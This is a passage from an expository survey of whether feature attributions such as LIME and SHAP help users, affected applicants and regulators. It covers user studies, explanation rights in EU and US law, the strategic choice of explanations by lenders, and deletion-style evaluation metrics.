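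Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 case study by Kaur and others among the evidence that common interpretability methods can fail to help people in practice. As an example of a task narrower than "debugging", they describe a data scientist who worries that a model detects tennis rackets by the people holding them. This worry is specific enough that a team can test whether an attribution method reveals the fault more reliably than a simpler diagnostic. Chen and colleagues also warn that a method that passes this test may not work for objects that rarely appear together, where it is harder to tell whether the model's output for one depends on the other.

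## Do attributions help people judge when to rely on a prediction?

Unlike the workers who marked misleading words for deletion, a loan officer can't change the model she uses. She has to decide whether to follow each prediction it gives her. Ribeiro and colleagues promised that LIME would help with this decision too, as it helps the doctor in their flu example. Researchers have since tested whether attributions help crowd workers, clinicians and fraud analysts in this way, and have mostly found that they don't.

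### Trust and appropriate reliance

Many user studies measure trust as a feeling that people report on a questionnaire, but appropriate reliance depends on what people do when the model is right and when it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust and make reliance less appropriate, because it can make the model's wrong predictions seem sensible as well as its right ones.

Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 applications and the model is right about 80 of them. Each decision is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong prediction gives the right decision. The numbers are invented:

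| | Right predictions she follows (of 80) | Wrong predictions she follows (of 20) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 8 | 76 | 80 |
| With explanations | 74 | 14 | 88 | 80 |

With explanations, she agrees with the model in 12 more cases. In six of them she would otherwise have overridden a right prediction, and in the other six she would otherwise have caught a mistake. Her decisions are no better overall, and her over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) rises from 8 cases in 20 to 14. If the model were right in only 60 of the 100 cases, and she followed right and wrong predictions at the same rates as with the first model, explanations would lower her correct decisions from 75 to 67 or 68.

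An experiment that included only correct predictions would miss the problem and show her accuracy rising from 85% to 92.5%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. They acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice is a different matter. Their result doesn't show whether people learned when to rely on the advice or just relied on it more.

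If researchers ask people for their own prediction before showing them the AI's, they can separate the people the AI persuaded from those who already agreed with it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants predicted whether a student would drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.

### Apartment prices and a model in plain view

An attribution may fail to help because it describes the model badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight, but all versions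 gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

This did not test LIME or SHAP, but a linear model's interventional SHAP scores follow directly from its coefficients, so the coefficients are about as good as an attribution could be.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They also reported more confidence in those predictions than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow them any more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

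The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because of its large coefficient for bathrooms. More surprisingly, people who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and that earlier guesses about the model's output had raised their final estimates. They tested the first idea in a fourth experiment by telling some of the 800 participants that the combination was unusual. Among participants who weren't told, those who saw the coefficients again did worse.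 The message improved estimates, and there was no longer a significant difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't.

The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the coefficients. A professional with money at stake might do better. Still, one sentence about the input helped participants catch an error that the model's coefficients had not.

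### LIME's highlights against a confidence score

By 2020 several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, and the best policy is to let the AI decide alone.

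Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and looked for complementary performance, meaning that the two together beat either one alone. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. They paid for correct answers, with a bonus on the review tasks that nobody could earn by copying the AI.

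Everyone who got help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was right. Some people also saw the words that LIME had picked out as evidence for the recommendation. On the beer reviews, the results were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the recommendation and confidence | 89% |
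| The same, plus LIME's highlights | 88% |

The teams achieved complementary performance without the highlights. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant, and explanations did not significantly improve performance on the other two tasks either. For the law school questions, a person wrote short arguments to serve as explanations, because the researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones.

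On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's table. On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and so learned to be sceptical. If they are right, explanations are least dangerous for users who already know the answer and so need them least.

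The researchers tried to reduce over-reliance by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. People can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw a version with highlights chosen by a person rather than by LIME said the AI's assistance had been useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company choosing between these two interfaces by questionnaire would therefore have picked the highlights without significantly improving accuracy.

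A well-calibrated confidence score is hard to improve on because it gives the officer the chance that a prediction is wrong. At 63% confidence, about 37 of 100 such predictions will be wrong. The −0.17 beside Dana's debts shows that they lowered the model's output, but not how likely that output is to be wrong.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians can check an explanation against their expert knowledge, as Ribeiro's doctor did. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw an AI model's predictions without heatmaps, and the other half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that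 the model had relied on.

For three of the patients, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. For another three, they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

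With the heatmaps, clinicians regained about two points of the accuracy they lost when using the biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. But even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

Heatmaps can show that a model is biased without clinicians recognising it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and whose heatmaps highlighted irrelevant things such as low bone density. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using bone as a sign of age, and conclude that the prediction had no good basis. Healthcare Dive reported that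 nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many of them had no reason to read the heatmaps this way. The researchers suggested that training or explanations in words might help.

A heatmap may add little to an ordinary model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps from SmoothGrad. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, with 118 non-expert participants, counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Trust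 and satisfaction are feelings, and a clinic would still need to know whether the preferred explanations led to better diagnoses.

### LIME and SHAP in fraud review

Fraud analysts do a job similar to the loan officer's. They look at a purchase and a model's risk score, then approve or decline the purchase. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and two methods for tree models, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, on real transactions with a real fraud-prevention model. Three professional analysts worked first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score as well, and then with explanations too.

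The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations to the score recovered part of the lost accuracy. This result mildly supported using LIME and SHAP when analysts will see a score anyway, since they seemed to do better with an explanation than with the score alone.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the actual job. Four of the researchers had worked on the first study. They used the same three explanation methods and again had three professional analysts, but found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful.

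The first study shows how an unrealistic design can produce a benefit. Jesus and colleagues selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations make analysts slightly more suspicious, so they catch 5 more of every 100 frauds but wrongly decline 3 more of every 100 honest purchases.

| Share of purchases that are fraudulent | Gain from frauds caught | Loss from honest purchases declined | Change in accuracy |
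|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.5 points | −1.5 points | +1.0 point |
| 5% | +0.25 points | −2.85 points | −2.6 points |

The analysts behave identically in both rows, but the explanations look helpful in one and harmful in the other. Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, although a shop loses different amounts when it misses a fraud and when it refuses a legitimate customer.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also planned to compare the genuine explanations with ones from an ad hoc method. This is a valuable control because analysts might look more carefully at any case that comes with a list of reasons, whatever the reasons are. But with only three analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The two studies are stronger evidence that the first result was fragile than that explanations are useless in fraud review.

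A larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), compared eight versions of SHAP that differed in how they filled in absent features. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about loans, maternal health, income and fraud. They saw the model's score with or without an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of SHAP scores and a short list of reasons in words. After each decision they rated their confidence in it as weak, moderate or strong.

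The table gives odds ratios for four of the eight versions. A value of 1 means no change from having no explanation, and a value above 1 means higher odds of a correct decision or of a higher confidence rating:

| How SHAP filled in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole population (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| In keeping with the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 |
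| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| With random values from the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 |

None of the eight versions changed accuracy significantly. Conditional SHAP raised confidence the most, and it is also the version that can assign importance to features the model does not use.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine without enough scrutiny. Their data suggest this but don't establish it. They inferred the bias from the gap between confidence and accuracy, not from a rise in how often people followed wrong predictions. They write in the abstract that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the effect was clear only for some versions. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

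### The average over many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. It combined 370 effect sizes, each measuring one comparison, from 106 studies. Effect sizes from the same experiment share its participants, task or model, so they don't count as separate confirmations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, incorrectly describe the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies.

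Roughly half of the comparisons involved an explanation, and providing one did not lead to significantly better decisions. This result agrees with the individual experiments above, but it is an average over very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations could help while others do harm.

Later research is also mixed. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, cite studies in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right, and others in which they reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. In their own experiment, even fully correct explanations helped only some participants predict an AI's output. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several forms of support and concludes that the best one depends on the task. For verbal logical reasoning, explanations written by a language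 model led to the best performance. In the law school experiment, written arguments had no such advantage over a confidence score, so putting an explanation into words isn't enough by itself.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The best-known evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They treat reliance as a choice about effort. A person who receives a recommendation can do the task herself, use the explanation to check the recommendation, or accept it unchecked. She will tend to accept it unchecked if the other two options each take more effort than a right answer is worth to her.

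In maze experiments, participants had to find the right exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People could trace the route through an easy maze themselves, so an explanation saved little effort. A hard maze took a long time to solve, but if the AI highlighted its proposed route, a person could follow the line and see whether it ran through a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. The benefit was smaller when the explanation was harder to use. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

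This account helps explain several of the other results. A participant has to read a beer review to find out whether it is positive overall, even with LIME's highlights. If she reads only the highlighted words, she may miss a negative ending. The clinicians could compare a heatmap with their knowledge, but working out what the highlighted bone meant was harder than accepting the prediction. In the apartment experiments, using the warning about the unusual layout took almost no effort.

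However, a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the explanation contains a complete solution. The answer is correct if the route reaches the proposed exit without crossing a wall, and a person who sees it cross one has found a definite error.

### Can a user verify a prediction from its attribution?

An attribution is not a solution in this sense. The officer can confirm from Dana's file that her debt payments are 46% of her income, and she may agree that this is high. But she can't confirm that it should lower the estimate by 0.17 rather than 0.05, and if it were 0.05, Dana would have got the loan. Even if she could, the scores would explain only the model's output, but the officer wants to know whether Dana will repay.

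The officer also can't judge a prediction by whether the listed reasons look sensible. Someone with high debts and three late payments may still repay, so a prediction made for sensible reasons can be wrong. Odd-looking reasons can also lead to a correct prediction, as with the suppressor variables that cancel noise in other features. The doctor in the LIME paper can reject a flu prediction if the listed symptoms have nothing to do with flu. But if the listed symptoms are typical of flu and the patient has something else, the explanation will make the wrong prediction more convincing.

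Guo and colleagues prove that someone who had the features and the prediction, and could use both perfectly, would gain nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because it would contain no new information. Real people don't use information perfectly, so an explanation might still help them use the features and the prediction better.

Amarasinghe and colleagues hypothesised that explanations help analysts focus on the relevant data. Attributions may therefore have a more modest use, which is to help a busy person decide what to check. Suppose a clerk had typed Dana's income as $5,800 instead of $58,000. A large negative score for income would direct the officer to that line, and she could correct it. Or suppose she knows that Dana's three late payments resulted from a fault in the bank's payment system. The −0.12 suggests that this is relevant to the decision. In both cases the officer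 has information that the model lacks, and she can check one item without redoing the whole assessment.

She should then enter the corrected value and run the model again. To test this use, researchers could plant errors in some of the files and compare officers given attributions with officers given only a confidence score and a warning about unusual values. The apartment experiments suggest that the warning would be hard to improve on.

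## Can attributions justify a decision to the person it affects?

The loan officer can set a prediction aside, but Dana can only respond to the bank's decision. She may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time, which researchers call recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that contesting a decision and seeking recourse start from opposite assumptions. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right and asks what she should change, while one contesting it suspects a mistake and wants the bank to change its answer. Attributions can help Dana understand the refusal a little, but they are a poor guide to recourse and weak grounds for contesting the decision.

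### How much would Dana have to change?

Dana's estimate of 0.45 is 0.05 short of the bank's threshold, and her debts have a score of −0.17. She can't tell from that score whether a modest cut in her debts would get her the loan, though the numbers might lead her to think it would.

Suppose the average applicant has a debt ratio of 29%, and 15% of applicants have a ratio above 35%. The bank might use either of two models that add up separate effects and differ only in how they treat debt. The gradual model subtracts 0.01 for each percentage point. The cutoff model subtracts 0.20 from everyone above 35% and nothing from anyone else. Interventional SHAP gives Dana's debts −0.17 in both. (In the cutoff model, the average deduction is 15% of 0.20, or 0.03, and hers is 0.17 more than that.)

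| Dana's debt ratio | Gradual model's output | Cutoff model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (now) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 41% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 35% | 0.56 | 0.65 |

She gets the loan at a ratio of 41% with the gradual model, but with the cutoff model she could spend a year lowering her ratio to 36% and the bank would refuse her again with the same estimate.

A counterfactual explanation gives her the missing number: "You would have got the loan if your debt payments had been 41% of your income." If the bank uses the cutoff model, the figure is 35%. The bank finds this number by running the model on altered versions of her application.

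But the counterfactual leaves out the three late payments, which also counted against her. It also gives a target without a way to reach it. Huang and Grote cite Karimi and others, who object that counterfactuals usually treat features as if a person could change each one separately. Dana pays about $26,700 a year on an income of $58,000. She could reach 41% by cutting her payments by $2,900 a year. A raise of about $7,100 would have the same effect on the ratio, but the higher income might also improve her score. Karimi and others therefore recommend searching for the easiest *action* and working out its effects on other features. To do that, the bank needs to know how the features affect one another, which it doesn't need to know to run the model.

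Advice of this kind also goes out of date. If the bank retrains the model or raises its threshold while Dana is paying off her debts, she may reach 41% and still not get the loan.

### Grounds for a complaint

It may also be true that Dana would have got the loan if her account had been at a different branch. This counterfactual doesn't tell her how to improve her finances, but it is her best argument against the decision. Huang and Grote observe that the features useful for contesting a decision, such as race or age, tend to be ones a person can't easily change, while recourse needs features that she can. They conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. In one of their examples, an applicant called Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might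 report only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use the counterfactual about race as grounds for a complaint, whether or not it is the smallest change.

Someone has to find the counterfactual that reveals discrimination, and changing one forbidden feature at a time can miss it because these features can act together. For example, a woman who isn't white might still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but not if she were a white man. Checking every combination of five such yes-or-no features takes 31 counterfactuals for each applicant.

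A counterfactual about race can show that something was wrong with the applicant's own decision. It is harder to show that a prediction was inaccurate. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a bank reverse a decision by its own standards, and argue that LIME and counterfactuals don't provide it. In their example, LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would *raise* an applicant's chances. She reasonably thinks this is the wrong way round. But the numbers behind it might be these (they are invented):

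| Loan requested | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $12,000 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Suppose an applicant asks for a $10,000 loan and the model decides correctly, but LIME reveals that it would be wrong about a $12,000 loan. The error is in a nearby case, not hers. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. If an almost identical applicant would have been approved, the mistake may be that approval rather than her rejection.

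Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case:

- **Conflicting models.** Other models, equally well supported by the data, give her a different result.
- **Wrong data.** The bank has recorded something about her incorrectly, and the correct value would change the decision.
- **Neglected facts.** Something the model didn't consider would overturn its prediction.

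Huang and Grote give an example of the last kind. A hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. For wrong data, they recommend simply showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. A counterfactual would reveal a wrongly recorded debt ratio only if it happened to mention that ratio.

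Attributions are not on this list, although Dana might use a surprising score to find the record she should check. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review, which is a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues set. By that lower standard, the odd result about the larger loan might be useful, since a reviewer could look for better evidence.

### What the law requires

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before LIME. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In practice, lenders generally list no more than four reasons. A bank can easily produce such a list by ranking Dana's negative scores and turning the largest into sentences. The rule doesn't require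 lenders to explain how to get approved, so the bank needn't tell her about the 41%.

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this right included an explanation of an individual decision. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the regulation mentions such an explanation in Recital 71, but recitals don't bind as articles do.

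The EU Court of Justice largely settled this question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court's press release suggests that a company could tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

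That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, and Dana's −0.17 doesn't meet it. The words "actually applied" also matter for the choice of method, because conditional SHAP can give a score to a feature that the model ignores. A letter that listed such a feature as a reason would misinform the customer about which data the company used.

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A bank may therefore have to explain the score even when an officer signs the refusal.

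Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to certain high-risk systems when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the organisation using the system must provide the explanation. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that Article 86 doesn't cover credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. For credit, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. This right applies from 20 November 2026 to any assessment that involves automated processing, so lenders can't avoid it by adding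 a human decision-maker.

None of these provisions requires a particular method such as LIME or SHAP. Górski fears that lenders will comply by giving consumers technical output they can't use, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification of the decision as well as an account of how the system reached it. *An Uninterpretable Right* also argues that explanation rights are misleading, because legal and machine reasoning don't match.

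Górski is right that Dana deserves more than a bar chart. But the bank could easily abuse a justification alone by citing only her debts and late payments and leaving out the branch code. She needs a justification of the decision the model actually made, and the bank can't write one without a faithful account of the model.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

The bank has to explain the refusal, but it stands to lose if Dana contests it successfully. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on this conflict of interest. Developers debugging a model all want the most revealing explanation, but a bank facing a complaint is better off with one that the applicant can't contest. The bank can find one without lying, by choosing among the many explanations that experts would accept.

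The bank could hide the fault with Dana's branch code just by changing the comparison group, and every number in her explanation would still be correct. Suppose the model adds up separate effects, and applicants at branch 114 resemble other applicants in every other respect. The bank compares Dana only with applicants from her own branch, on the grounds that this compares like with like. Everyone in the background distribution now has her branch code, so interventional SHAP gives it a score of zero. The base value falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and the other five scores stay the same, so the total is still her 0.45.

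Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with an artificial dataset of two groups, where changing the reference data moves almost all of the credit from one feature to another. The bank can also choose among many counterfactuals. On German Credit, a public dataset with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

Dana sees only one of the possible explanations. Bordt and colleagues say that she couldn't identify the right one even if she saw them all, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. This is somewhat overstated, since there are exact answers to how Dana compares with all applicants and how she compares with applicants at her branch. But the bank picks the question and doesn't have to tell her which one it picked.

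These experiments show that lenders have room to choose, but not that any lender has misused it. Institutions can gain from explanations that people accept, though. UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation. The explanations weren't feature attributions and the case was imaginary. Still, a court could use explanations to reduce appeals, which would benefit the public only if the rulings were right.

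Acceptance can also conflict with what people need to know. Dong-Ilbo's *AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026) reports an Australian study of how 1,107 delivery riders reacted to fines imposed by an AI system. Riders accepted a fine more readily if the explanation described how they could have avoided it, or if it gave details of their own delivery. When it did both, they accepted the fine less readily, which the researchers attributed to mental overload. Dana needs both her own figures and the change that would have got her the loan. A company that designed its letters to win acceptance might leave one out.

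### Fixed methods, disclosure and outside tests

A regulator could take the choice of method away from the bank, for example by requiring interventional SHAP with all of the previous year's applicants as the background. Dana's branch code would then reappear. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements, which offers some groundwork for such a rule.

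However, the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict the progression of diabetes. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but even when they agreed on a patient, their SHAP explanations could differ. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. A bank could therefore follow the prescribed method and pick a model whose explanations look harmless. This is more work than changing the background, so the rule would still remove the easiest ways to hide a fault. But it would also commit everyone to the question that the method answers, and a rule requiring SHAP scores wouldn't give Dana her 41%.

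Disclosure would let an expert see that the bank had compared Dana only with customers of her own branch, and object. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court held that a company claiming such details are trade secrets must still give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 without further information from the developer. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with the source code and training data could catch a badly implemented method, but often still couldn't show that one reasonable choice was better than another.

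Bordt and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. An examiner has to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and once she can run it, she no longer needs the explanation. She can submit test applications or compare approval rates between groups. This is the best of the replies, because the examiner chooses what to test instead of the bank. But Bordt and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish which legal requirements can be checked this way, and that a thorough examination could take a lot of staff and money. They add that a society unwilling to leave lenders any discretion would have to forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

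An audit of the whole model also might not answer Dana's question about her own case. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants put a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. Dana could ask what would have happened with a debt ratio of 41%, or at another branch. The number has to be limited because people could use unlimited queries to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Since most applicants wouldn't know what to ask, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers with legal and statistical knowledge. Dana has no reason to suspect her branch code, for example, but a case worker who had seen several odd refusals from branch 114 would know to ask about it. Huang and Grote acknowledge that providing case workers would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

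## How are attribution methods tested, and what do the tests measure?

Experiments with clinicians or fraud analysts are slow and expensive, so researchers who propose an attribution method often test it more cheaply. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the tests into three levels. At the most demanding level, experts use the explanations in their real work, and researchers measure whether that work improves, for example whether doctors make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted such studies to include explanations written by people, for comparison.

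The middle level uses real people but a simplified task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, say what would have to change to alter a prediction, or predict the model's output (forward simulation). The cheapest level uses no people. A program computes a proxy metric, a score that researchers take as a sign of an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that far more papers claim to test faithfulness than include a user study.

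A proxy metric makes sense only if someone has shown that it correlates with how well explanations work for people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommended tests without people mainly for kinds of explanation that human experiments had already validated, but also allowed such tests when a method was immature or a human experiment would be unethical. They proposed finding out which proxies to trust by building a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well the method worked for the task. They expected this to be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment.

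Most proxy metrics for attributions are meant to measure faithfulness. They can fail because the score doesn't reflect faithfulness, or because a more faithful explanation doesn't help anyone.

### Deleting the most important features

If an attribution correctly identifies which features matter, removing the top ones should change the model's output a lot. A deletion test, like the one on LendingClub loans, removes features one at a time, from highest attribution score to lowest, and records the output after each removal. The faster the output falls, the better the method scores. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features in the same order, which should make the output rise quickly.

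*RISE* (2018), which introduced an attribution method for images, proposed both tests. It argued that people can't judge whether an explanation gives the true cause of a model's decision, so tests are better without human judges. But these tests have to replace a removed feature with something, as SHAP does, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 2 points for each year in her current job and 1 point for each $10,000 of income. An applicant with six years in her job and an income of $90,000 gets 12 + 9 = 21 points. The average applicant has been in the job for five years and earns $40,000, which gives 14 points. Method A ranks her job first, and method B ranks her income first. The last column of the table averages the three outputs, and a lower average is better:

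| Removed features become | Method | Nothing removed | One removed | Both removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A (job first) | 21 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Zero | B (income first) | 21 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| The average applicant's | A (job first) | 21 | 19 | 14 | 18 |
| The average applicant's | B (income first) | 21 | 16 | 14 | 17 |

The test favours whichever method fills in missing features the way the test does. Method A scores better if the test sets removed features to zero, and method B scores better if it sets them to their average, though neither method is wrong. SHAP could match either one, depending on its baseline. With a baseline of zero, it would give the job 12 and the income 9, which is method A's ranking. With the average applicant as its baseline, it would give them 2 and 5, which is method B's.

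Deletion and insertion tests can also favour different rankings, because deletion rewards putting first the features the decision can't be made without, while insertion rewards putting first features that are enough to produce it. Suppose a model approves anyone who submits at least one proof of income and at least one proof of identity, and an applicant has sent a payslip, a tax return, a passport and a driving licence. One ranking puts both proofs of income at the top, and another puts the payslip first and the passport second. The first ranking does better in a deletion test, because removing both proofs of income ends the approval after two steps, while the second ranking takes three. The second ranking does better in an insertion test, because a payslip and a passport are enough for approval, while a payslip and a tax return aren't.

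The same conflict occurs with real networks. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) tested LIME and DeepLIFT, the method DeepSHAP builds on, on ImageNet photographs. LIME scored better on insertion (0.34 against 0.28, where higher is better), while DeepLIFT scored better on deletion (0.014 against 0.051, where lower is better). Scores varied widely around these averages, so the insertion result in particular is a weak reason to prefer LIME.

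*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that changing one setting could improve one score while worsening the other. When its attribution method divided images into fewer, larger cells, the maps were more spread out and scored better on insertion. Sharper maps scored better on deletion. The paper argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black image that looks nothing like a real input. The argument is sensible, but the paper's own method also leads on deletion, while RISE does well on insertion.

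### Removing features and retraining

Deletion tests give a network images unlike those it was trained on, so its output may collapse because the picture is unfamiliar, whichever pixels are missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

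Their solution, called remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the attribution method scores.

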